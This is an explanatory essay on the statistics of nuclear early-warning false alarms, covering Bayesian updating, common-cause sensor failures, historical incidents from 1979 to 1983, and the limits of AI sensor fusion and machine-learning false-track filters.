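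The premise that an attack is very rare holds for ordinary days on every estimate here, but it can stop being true within a week. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over the sixty-six years, in 0.13% of the time. If so, the risk that month was at least 10 / 0.13 = 77 times the average. Hellman's model uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next crisis will come, but an officer on duty knows whether one is under way and so should not use the long-run average.

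### Updating in two stages

Officers may know that tension is high and still be unsure how likely an attack is. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, the risk analysts Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck separate uncertainty about events and signals (whether there is an attack and whether the sensor will report it) from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They ask how to treat the second kind without breaking the rules of probability.

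Officers can calculate the probability of an attack in two stages. First, they list the background hypotheses that would give different attack rates, and revise the probability of each hypothesis as new evidence arrives. Then they work out the probability of attack under each hypothesis and average the results, weighted by the revised probabilities.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an adversary is either calm or preparing for war. A calm adversary attacks once in 1,000 years, while one preparing for war has a 20% chance of attacking within thirty days. Officers initially put the probability of preparation at 1%. Intelligence then reports that submarines are leaving port and leaders are moving to shelters, which is 11 times as likely if the adversary is preparing as if it is calm. The odds of preparation become (1/99) × 11 = 1/9, which is a probability of 10%.

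Suppose an alert arrives from a system that averages 0.857 false alerts a year, or 0.0705 in thirty days. If the adversary is preparing, the system raises on average 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 true alerts and 0.0705 false ones in thirty days, or 0.2685 in all. If the adversary is calm, almost all alerts are false, so the average is about 0.0705. An alert is therefore 0.2685 / 0.0705 = 3.8 times as likely under preparation, which raises the odds of preparation from 1:9 to about 3.8:9, a probability of 29.7%.

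Given the alert, the probability of attack is 0.198 / 0.2685 = 73.8% if the adversary is preparing and 0.12% if it is calm. The overall probability is

0.297 × 73.8% + 0.703 × 0.12% = 22%

An officer who skipped the first stage and kept the probability of preparation at 10% after the alert would calculate 0.1 × 73.8% + 0.9 × 0.12% = 7.5%, a third of the right figure. The intelligence affects the result even more. Without it, the probability of preparation would have started at 1%, and the same alert would have meant a 2.8% chance of attack.

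### When tension counts as evidence

As Blair described NORAD's rule, strategic warning counted as much as a sensor, so in a crisis one sensor alarm was enough for high confidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) add in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* that NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack, because it feared that saboteurs might disable a sensor beforehand. A rise in tension and a broken radar could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning.

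Russian procedures appear to have been similar in some ways. According to Barrett and colleagues, a high alert might have made the satellite signal less important for activating the leaders' command system. Radar data alone could support a warning of missile attack, though the criteria for identifying targets might then be stricter.

It is sound to let intelligence affect the judgement, as the two-stage example did, and an officer who ignored war preparations would be making a mistake. Giving it equal weight is doubtful, because that is right only if strategic warning distinguishes attack from peace as well as a radar does.

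Tension is stronger evidence of an attack if it is rare. Even if every attack came during a period of tension, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than one divided by the share of peacetime that is tense. American forces were on heightened alert for thirty days in the Cuban crisis. If only those thirty days in sixty-six years counted as tense, the ratio could reach about 800. If three years counted, to include other crises and the early 1980s, it could be no more than 66 / 3 = 22. By comparison, a radar that confirmed 99% of attacks and 0.1% of false satellite alerts would have a ratio of 990 (both rates are assumed).

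The intelligence must also add information that the other evidence doesn't already contain. Suppose the officers in the example raise the probability of preparation because of the submarines, then receive a separate intelligence assessment based on the same submarines and count it as further evidence. If they apply the factor of 11 twice, they put the odds of preparation before the alert at 121 to 99 instead of 1 to 9. They would then take the same alert to mean a 61% chance of attack, when the correct figure is 22%.

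Fear can also change what counts as an alert. Operators who expect an attack may report ambiguous data they would otherwise discard, and a rule that accepts one sensor lets more false alerts through. In the crisis with a 1% chance of attack within a month, the attack rate is about twelve times that of the century example. If the relaxed rules let through more than twelve times as many false alerts, precision falls below its peacetime level. In an extreme case, officers would treat every display conference on a possible threat as a serious warning. At the 1977 to 1983 average, the month would have 11.7 false warnings, and precision would be 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 11.7) = 0.08%. The stricter peacetime standard of a threat assessment conference gave 1.1%.

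A sensor outage is evidence of attack only if outages are more common just before attacks than at other times. That is plausible, since an attacker would want to blind the radars. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, even during a crisis.

Some feedback between the two sides is harder to classify. Barrett and colleagues note that Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same thirty days as American forces in 1962. Each side's alert gave the other a reason to expect an attack. An analyst who treated the Soviet alert as independent evidence of hostile plans would have overlooked that it was a response to American actions. The analyst should still have raised the estimated chance of an attack somewhat, because forces on alert are more likely to launch by mistake.

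### Whether AI can supply a better prior

AI systems now forecast political events about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

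Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this conclusion, reporting that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in a small sample of client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term.

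For nuclear attack, the rarity of the event is a bigger problem than the short horizon. In the spring round, Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions about events that resolved between January and May 2026. Suppose every event in a tournament of that size had a true probability of 0.1%, close to the monthly chance of attack in the century example. The expected number of events would be 0.3, and the chance that none happened would be 0.999^297 = 74%. If none happened, a forecaster who gave each event 0.01% would score better than one who gave the correct 0.1%. In about three out of four such tournaments, a forecaster would therefore score better with an estimate ten times too low, and that error would carry over directly into the calculated precision of an alert.

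Forecasters also have less information about a surprise nuclear attack than about ordinary questions. For an election, they have polls and the results of earlier elections. A government planning a surprise attack would hide its preparations and might plant false signs of calm, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack from which a model could learn the pattern.

AI may be more useful for forecasting crises. Hellman suggests that analysts could concentrate on how often major crises occur and set aside the harder question of how often they lead to war. Mobilisations, border clashes and broken negotiations are common enough for developers to test forecasts of them. Officers could use a model that reliably recognised the start of a dangerous crisis to decide which row of the table above applied. Estimates of the chance that a crisis would lead to an attack would still depend on judgements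 like Kennedy's and Bundy's, which differed by a factor of at least 33.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also make the prior worse. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an incident from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

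Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which military officials are used to trusting. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

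The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. A Pentagon official declined to discuss the case with Europa Press, saying only that the department was committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

Nobody in this episode thought missiles were on their way, and the report did not enter the nuclear warning system. But it was the kind of evidence analysts use in strategic estimates. A boarding might also have started a real crisis with a nuclear-armed state, which would have raised the true base rate as well as the estimated one.

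In the two-stage example, intelligence of war preparations had a likelihood ratio of 11. Suppose such reports appeared in 55% of cases when the adversary was preparing for war and 5% when it was calm. If careless use of AI raised the 5% to 10%, the ratio would fall to 5.5, and the chance of attack after a report and then an alert would be 13%. Officers who did not know that the reports had become less reliable would still calculate 22%.

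The format could also lead a reader to count the same evidence twice, the error that turned 22% into 61%. The chatbot had mixed secret intelligence with public sources, so a reader who later saw the same signals intelligence separately could take it as confirmation. The reader cannot detect the repetition if the finished report does not list its sources.

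## How independent sensors can overcome a low base rate, and what limits them

A second sensor that observes a missile independently of the first supplies new information, so officers can multiply the two sensors' likelihood ratios. Counting one intelligence report twice, by contrast, is a mistake because the second copy contains nothing new. Using independent sensors is the best reply to the base-rate argument because no single alert then has to be sufficient evidence of an attack.

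### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The detector in the century example had a likelihood ratio of 990, and only about 1 in 5,310 of its alerts was true. Now add a second detector with the same assumed 99% hit rate and 0.1% false-positive rate, and count a warning only when both raise an alert in the same ten-minute window. If their errors are independent,

P(both alert | attack) = 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

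P(both alert | no attack) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The combined ratio is 0.9801 / 0.000001 = 980,100, which is 990 × 990. The prior odds of 1 to 5,255,999 become

(1 / 5,255,999) × 980,100 = 1 / 5.36

or a probability of 16%. Over a year there are 52,560 × 0.000001 = 0.053 joint false alerts, about one in 19 years, and 0.0098 true ones.

A third detector multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 185 to 1, so 99.5% of warnings are true. All three detectors then give a false alert together about once in 19,000 years. Requiring all three to agree also means missing a few more attacks, because together they catch only 0.99³ = 97% of them.

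The multiplication is valid only if the detectors are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether an attack is under way, the output of one detector tells us nothing more about the output of the other:

P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A)

and the same with "no A" in place of A. Two good detectors are not independent overall, since a real attack sets off both, and an alert from one therefore makes an alert from the other more likely. The condition is that in peacetime a false alert on one does not make a false alert on the other more likely, and that during an attack a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

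The ten-minute window, which dropped out of the earlier formula for precision, matters here because it sets how close together two alerts must come to count as agreement. Shortening the window to five minutes halves the number of chance coincidences if each detector's yearly number of false alerts stays the same.

### A shared cause sets a floor

Suppose now that 1% of each detector's false positives have a cause that sets off every detector at once, such as a fault in a computer that handles all their data. This is a common-cause failure. In any quiet window, the shared cause strikes with probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The remaining false positives, 0.00099 for each detector, are still independent. For two detectors,

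P(both alert | no attack) = 0.00001 + 0.00099² = 0.00001098

That gives 0.58 joint false alerts a year, eleven times as many as before, and precision falls from 16% to 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.577) = 1.7%. With three detectors, the probability of a joint false alert is 0.00001 + 0.00099³ = 0.000010001, which still gives 0.53 joint false alerts a year and a precision of 1.8%.

The third detector adds so little because, when the first two raise a false alert together, the shared cause is responsible in 0.00001 / 0.00001098 = 91% of cases, and it triggers the third as well. The first detector's alert multiplies the odds of attack by 990, the second's by 90 and the third's by only 1.09. A fourth detector's alert would multiply them by 0.99. Requiring its agreement would remove almost no false alerts and would cause a few more missed attacks.

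The shared cause alone produces 0.01 × 52.56 = 0.53 false alerts a year, and adding more detectors exposed to it cannot bring the total below that. The table shows the same calculation for other assumed shares.

| Share of each detector's false positives with a shared cause | Joint false alerts a year, two detectors | Precision, two detectors | Joint false alerts a year, three detectors | Precision, three detectors |
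|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 15.7% | 0.00005 | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.058 | 14.5% | 0.0053 | 64.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.105 | 8.5% | 0.053 | 15.6% |
| 1% | 0.58 | 1.7% | 0.53 | 1.8% |

A warning from three detectors is at least as likely to be true as false only if the shared cause accounts for no more than about 1 in 5,400 of each detector's false positives.

The 1% is an assumption, but it is not unreasonably high. NORAD's spokesmen thought two or three false transmissions a year were possible, which would equal 2.6% to 3.8% of the 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979. The comparison is rough because not every such fault would look like warnings from several sensors at once.

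Adding a detector can still lower the minimum false-alarm rate if whatever causes the other detectors to fail together doesn't affect the new one. The new detector would need its own power, computers and communications, and it would have to respond to a different signal from the one that misleads the others.

### What dual phenomenology protects against

Dual phenomenology is meant to meet the last of these conditions. In October 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. A second radar of the same design might have made the same mistake. An infrared satellite would not have, because it detects heat from burning rocket motors rather than radar echoes.

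NORAD graded its confidence partly by counting sensors. Barrett and colleagues write that a satellite detection justified low confidence if one radar system confirmed it and high confidence if several separate radar systems did. In normal times, only a high-confidence assessment would lead to a missile attack conference.

Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, one began with a single radar's mistake, one with real Soviet missiles in March 1980, and two with data-handling faults at NORAD. The calculation that gave one joint false alert in 19 years covers only unrelated errors made by two sensors within the same few minutes, so it leaves out the causes of all four conferences.

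Satellites can detect a missile's heat and radars its solid body, but both can be right about the missile without showing that it is part of an attack. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, remarked that launches from the Kurile site were not unusual. In March 1980, the uncertainty was where one of the missiles launched from there would land, and a different kind of sensor could not have resolved it any sooner. The same difficulty arose in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. A second radar would only have confirmed that the rocket was there. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

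Real launches can also seem to confirm a false alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Suppose there are about 1,000 launches a year worldwide, spread evenly over time. A year has 52,560 ten-minute windows, so about 1.9% of them would contain a launch. If officers accepted any launch anywhere as confirmation, the satellites' likelihood ratio would drop from 990 to about 50. The confirming sensor therefore has to match the first on the number of missiles, their origin and their course.

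Sensors may also miss the same attack. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much weaker infrared signatures than ballistic missiles, so a rule that requires satellites and radars to agree could leave an attack with these weapons unconfirmed. In the calculations above, the second detector catches 99% of the attacks that the first one catches, but the figure could be far lower for these weapons.

### The simulated raid of November 1979

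On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to President Carter that a test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The satellites and radars were working normally, and none had detected such an attack.

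The screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed output from NORAD's computer, so the three command posts' displays amounted to one source, though they might have looked like three separate detections. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some sensors, and within a minute they had noticed things that could not have been there in a real mass attack.

The silence of the sensors was very strong evidence against an attack. Suppose that the satellites and the radars would each miss an attack 1% of the time, independently, as in the century example. Both would be silent in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of attacks, and almost always when the display was wrong. Their silence therefore divides the odds of attack by about 10,000. An officer who had put the chance of attack at one half should have put it at about 1 in 10,000 after checking the sensors. Even this is too high, because a satellite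 is much less likely to overlook 200 missiles than to overlook one.

Brown reported that officers had conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. Either would be much of the 12 minutes a submarine-launched missile might need to reach its target. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's airborne command post, without him on board.

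Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow crossed into the regular display. In a letter published by the Archive, NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the failure. It might have been human error, computer error or both. If engineers can't reproduce a common cause, they have little basis for estimating how often it will recur.

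Soviet systems made similar errors. Podvig reports that in January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to demonstrate it to a visiting Communist Party official. The training data contained a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, another Soviet computer processed an American missile's path, which had been stored for calibration, as a real one.

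### The faulty chip of June 1980

The faulty circuit of June 1980 also lay between the sensors and the screens, but it produced a much less convincing false attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, traces false alarms on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June to the same component. The first lasted six seconds. Because one faulty part can cause several alarms, an analyst should not treat successive alarms as independent either.

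On 3 June, SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200. Six minutes after the first indication, it showed 2,020 more, supposedly reported by the radars that watch for land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones listed as having already landed. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile.

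SAC's screen and the Pentagon's both showed an attack but differed in almost every other detail. NORAD's screen, the satellites and the radars showed no attack. These differences were evidence of a fault, because a circuit that inserts a digit at random will usually send different numbers to different places, while a real attack should look much the same to every post with a working connection. Officers had no such clue in November 1979, when the test scenario was a coherent raid designed to look real.

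How well a command post could check NORAD's data depended on which sensors reported to it directly. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results. SAC could therefore check the false reports of submarine-launched missiles against direct data from both the satellites and that radar. For the 2,020 land-based missiles, it had direct data from the satellites but not from any radar.

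After 3 June, engineers changed the software to catch the error if it recurred, but the software missed it on 6 June. NORAD then moved its warnings to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

Later repairs addressed the shared causes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes a separate $16 million test centre intended to keep tests off the live computers. NORAD also changed the messages it sent to check its lines. These had been attack warnings with the missile count left blank, so one wrong digit could turn a line check into a false warning of attack. The new ones were ordinary test messages with no field for a missile count.

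In the century example, this sort of repair improves precision more than another sensor does. Cutting the shared cause from 1% of false positives to 0.1% raises the precision of two detectors from 1.7% to 8.5%, while adding a third detector instead raises it only to 1.8%. But engineers can remove only the causes they have found. Four years after the first repairs, the auditors reported in testimony titled *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events were still occurring.

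### Five missiles in September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite command centre reported an American missile launch, and a few minutes later several more. According to Podvig, Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

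The repeated detections agreed, but they all came through the same satellite system and software. An analyst who treated five detections as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 990, would have multiplied the odds of attack by 990⁵, or about 950 trillion. But bad lighting that causes one false detection can easily cause five, so the later detections may have added almost no evidence.

The picture came from the same satellite sensor as the computer's alarm, but it was more useful because it did not pass through the program that had caused the error. The Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so its radars would have detected missiles too late to settle the matter quickly.

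Petrov gave three other reasons for disbelieving the warning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension of that autumn, which is a judgement about the base rate. The system was new and known to raise false alarms, which concerns its false-positive rate. Finally, the raid was too small. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, quotes Petrov as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

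That remark is a judgement about how often an attack would begin with about five missiles, compared with how often a fault would show about five. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of American first strikes would begin with so few, and that half of the satellite system's false alarms would show so few. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.5 = 1/50, so an officer who would otherwise have put the probability of an attack at 50% should lower it to 1/51, or about 2%.

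The 1% is the weak part of this reasoning because it depends on American plans that Petrov could not know. An attacker might first launch a few missiles to destroy radars or kill the leadership. An attacker who knew that officers dismissed small raids would also have a reason to start with a small raid. A handful of missiles could also be an unauthorised or accidental launch.

Raid size also cannot distinguish a real attack from a fault that imitates a mass attack, as the test scenario of November 1979 did. If 90% of real first strikes and 90% of test scenarios were massive, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the reported raid size would not change the odds. Officers therefore need to know which faults could have produced an alarm before they can interpret the raid size.

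Sources disagree about how close the incident came to war. Kimball follows Petrov's account of refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks the first alarm went automatically up the whole chain, and that higher centres would probably have recognised it as false in any case. At that stage they could at most have sent a preliminary command, which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order.

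### Whether fusion software would have believed the tape

Sensor fusion by AI could help with the problem of shared causes, or hide it. Software can estimate how often sensors have made errors together and give their agreement less weight, which a hurried officer might not do. But if designers wrongly assume the sensors are independent, the program will overstate the chance of attack. With three detectors and a 1% shared cause, it would report 99.5% when the right figure was 1.8%. To learn the right figure from experience, developers would need a record of joint false alerts, which happen less than once a year in this example.

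In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the security researcher Herbert Lin (2025) makes a stronger objection, arguing that an AI combining all the early-warning data "would almost certainly have interpreted" the November 1979 incident as a real attack. A realistic training tape, by definition, supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so a person or system can recognise it as false only by looking outside that data. National leaders who trusted such an AI would have had false confidence in its answer.

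This logic is sound for a tape that replaces every input. If the tape and a real attack produce identical data, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no detector can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. Developers would also have to train a detector on simulated attacks, because they have no real ones to use, so it would learn to recognise a good training tape as an attack.

But by Brown's account, the 1979 test scenario appeared on NORAD's display while the satellites and radars went on reporting nothing. Software that read only the display would very likely have treated the test as a real attack. If it had also received the direct feeds, it would have had more than 200 missiles in one input and none in the others. Officers noticed that mismatch in about a minute, and a simple program that compared the counts could have flagged it, so the choice of which data to connect mattered more that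 day than how sophisticated the analysis was.

Direct feeds can also carry false data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two failures on consecutive days in March 1980. On 5 March, the computer at a new submarine-warning radar on the west coast treated a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. On 6 March, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia caused test data to go out as real. One memorandum attributes the second error to the operator in Australia, and another to an incorrect order from the United States. If both errors had happened within the same few minutes, with matching simulations, the satellites and the radars would have seemed to confirm each other.

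Officers recognised both errors immediately because a NORAD general was monitoring each test. For the 6 March test, everyone involved had also received 72 hours' notice. This supports Lin, since the deciding evidence lay outside the sensor data. A possible remedy is to give the software that evidence as data provenance, a record of where each reading came from and what has happened to it since.

Test schedules would be part of that record. Suppose tests are in progress 2% of the time, an attack is equally likely at any time, and half of all false alerts occur during tests. Learning that a test is under way then divides the odds that an alert is real by 25 (a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.5 = 1/25). This evidence is useful but far from conclusive, and an attacker who knew the schedule could strike during a test.

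Provenance records can also be wrong. The switch in Australia was part of the system for telling test data from real data, and it failed. A program that relied only on the data's label would have accepted the test data as real. The advance notice worked as a check because it reached people by a route that did not depend on the switch.

### Fusion in China's warning system

China is building the satellites and large radars it would need to launch a counterstrike before incoming weapons explode. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that the country probably lacks dual-phenomenology safeguards. China has two kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom find little sign of a rule requiring confirmation from both before nuclear use.

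Their evidence comes mostly from Chinese technical and military writing. Several Chinese analysts hope that AI in early-warning sensors will help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. Researchers connected to the armed forces have proposed using machine learning to merge measurements from several sensors into one identification of a missile. Richter and Tom think China may prefer this way to reduce false alarms, because waiting for a second sensor would slow the response. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried more about missed detections than about false ones.

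Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce noise, keep working if one sensor fails and detect a missile sooner. But they worry that a single combined verdict may hide what each sensor detected. An officer told that an attack is 98% likely cannot tell whether two kinds of sensor agreed or one gave a very strong signal while the other detected nothing. In November 1979, the absence of detections showed that the alarm was false.

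Richter and Tom say that outsiders cannot know China's rules with high confidence, and that research on sensor fusion does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule. The absence of public discussion is especially weak evidence, because a government might well keep such a rule secret. Some Chinese writers take false alarms seriously. In a 2021 article in the army's newspaper, one warned against automated retaliation and cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

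They think one sign of a real safeguard would be separate algorithms that each assess data from one kind of sensor. An officer could then see whether the satellite and radar programs gave the same result. A fusion program, which combines data from different sensors, could still provide advice alongside them.

Separate programs can still make the same errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that an error in one AI model could spread through connected systems, and that people under extreme stress tend to trust machines too much. As of September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But if a state trained one program for satellites and another for radars on attacks from the same simulator, a realistic exercise that reached both inputs could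 set off both programs. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence of a real attack than agreement between programs whose errors were independent.

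## Whether more capable models can cut false alerts far enough

Agreement between warning programs would matter less if each program's false alerts were rarer than attacks. The base-rate argument assumes that nobody can make them that rare. The best-documented attempt to cut false alerts with AI is a US Space Force project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which works at the lowest stage of the warning chain.

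### From 1,200 false tracks to 240

Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). Infrared satellites detect much besides missiles, including explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

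The project's software, trained on operational records, classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and none of the real ones. At that rate, the ratio of false to real tracks would fall from 1,200:1 to 0.2 × 1,200 = 240:1, and precision would rise from 1 / 1,201 = 0.08% to 1 / 241 = 0.41%. For a remaining track to be as likely real as false, the software would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false tracks, or 99.9%.

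Operators would still notice the difference. In a thirty-day month, 6,500 tracks come to nine an hour, or an average of 6.6 minutes for each. An 80% cut would leave fewer than two an hour, or an average of 33 minutes for each.

It is less certain that the software never discards a real missile. If the study had the same mix of real and false tracks as the operational system, only about 83 of its 100,000 tracks were real. Software that discarded 3% of real tracks would still have had an 8% chance of discarding none of those 83 (0.97^83). The developers may have included a larger share of real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

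"Real" here means only that the track was a missile event. The figures imply 6,500 / 1,201 = 5.4 real events a month, or about 65 a year. If nuclear attack comes once a century, as assumed earlier, there are about 6,500 real missile events for each attack. Even if software removed every false track, the chance that a given event was a nuclear attack would be about 1 in 6,500.

The Iranian barrage of 13 April 2024 was an extreme case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes Space Force crews following about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. An alarm sounded for each new track, and two operators checked where it was going. A perfect false-track filter would have passed all of those missiles because they were real. The crews could tell that the United States was not under attack because the flight paths ended in or near Israel.

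The Space Force's counts are hard to reconcile. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reports that the US military tracked more than 11,000 launches in the war between Russia and Ukraine alone. At 65 real events a year, it would take about 170 years to reach that number. The project team must have been counting something narrower than launches, perhaps by grouping many launches into one event. The counts may also differ because the software handles only some of the data. According to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, the cut applies to tracks from the infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit. The 1,200:1 ratio is useful for judging the filter, but it should not be taken as the error rate of the whole warning system.

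### Whether the software entered service

Sodders expected the Space Force to accept the software by March 2025, and Reim also gave 2025 as the year the software would go into use. Neither the Space Force nor the contractor, Northrop Grumman, appears to have announced that this happened or published a false-track rate from daily use.

The processing software that a Colorado squadron accepted in September 2025 belongs to a different programme and was developed by another company, SciTec. The U.S. Space Force says the software is more accurate and works at a faster cadence. Space Systems Command, which bought it, says it also tracks for longer and detects more quickly. SciTec (2025) says that the whole system uses AI, which has greatly increased its sensitivity. None of the three mentions the false-track software or gives a figure for false tracks. The Space Force may have absorbed Northrop's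 work into the new system, delayed it or dropped it.

It is also unclear whether operators were ever meant to see fewer tracks. Sodders describes software that reduces the false events presented to them. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to an operator to decide. This avoids discarding a real missile, but operators still see the false tracks, so the number of alerts falls only if they come to trust the "doubtful" label.

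### Hits against false positives

Engineers often describe a detector with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the false-positive rate and the vertical axis shows the hit rate, both from 0 to 100%. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A threshold so high that nothing exceeds it puts the point in the bottom left corner, and lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. A better detector has a curve that rises more steeply from the left edge.

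The false-track study reported one such point, with a hit rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 20%. For an alert to have even odds of being real, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. A stricter threshold might bring the software closer to that, but only by discarding some real missiles, and nobody has published how many.

For nuclear attack, the useful part of the curve is narrower still. The likelihood ratio of an alert is the height of a point on the curve divided by its distance from the left edge. That ratio was 990 for the detector in the century example, and it would have to be about 5.3 million for an alert to be as likely true as false. Even if the detector caught every attack, its false-positive rate could be no more than 1 in 5.3 million. On a plot ten centimetres wide, that rate is 19 millionths of a millimetre from the left edge.

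The share of attacks the detector would still catch at that point depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve in quiet windows and another bell curve of the same width during attacks. A hit rate of 99% with a false-positive rate of 0.1% means the centres of the bell curves are 5.4 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures a bell curve's width). Raising the threshold until true and false alerts were equally common would cut false alerts from 52.56 a year to about one in 170 years, but it would also lower the hit rate from 99% to about 60%. Catching 99% of attacks with one false alert a century would require a separation of 7.4 standard deviations.

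A 37% increase in separation would therefore cut false alerts 5,256-fold, so the premise that nobody can make false alerts rarer than attacks looks weak. However, the calculation assumes that the bell curve still holds for events that occur once a century, which is probably false. A test scenario in the live computers can produce a higher score than any ordinary quiet window would, and a detector that separates ordinary windows better may still give it the same high score.

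The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of performance, barely reflects performance in this region. The century detector has an area of 0.9999 if its scores follow bell curves. A second detector might catch 90% of attacks with no false alerts at its strictest setting, but do no better than chance on the rest. Its area would be 0.95, so a developer comparing areas would reject it in favour of the century detector.

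Engineers can also use a better curve either to reduce false alerts at the same hit rate or to detect fainter objects with the same number of false alerts. SciTec's statement describes the second use, with the system detecting "more and stealthier threats sooner". That may be the right choice for defending troops against conventional missiles, but a higher hit rate barely raises precision.

### What the data allow

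The data determine the best possible curve. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, at any given false-positive rate, no rule catches more attacks than one that raises an alert when the likelihood ratio of the data is above a threshold. A more capable model can estimate that ratio better. But if an attack and a harmless event produce the same data, any model will give them the same score, and only new data can separate them.

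Suppose that one in 1,000 of the century detector's false alerts comes from data identical to those of a real attack. A perfect model would discard the other 999 in every 1,000, leaving 52.56 / 1,000 = 0.053 false alerts a year. Precision would rise from 0.019% to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.053) = 16%, and no model could raise it further with the same data. The one in 1,000 is an invented figure. The true share is unknown, so we can't calculate how far better models could raise precision.

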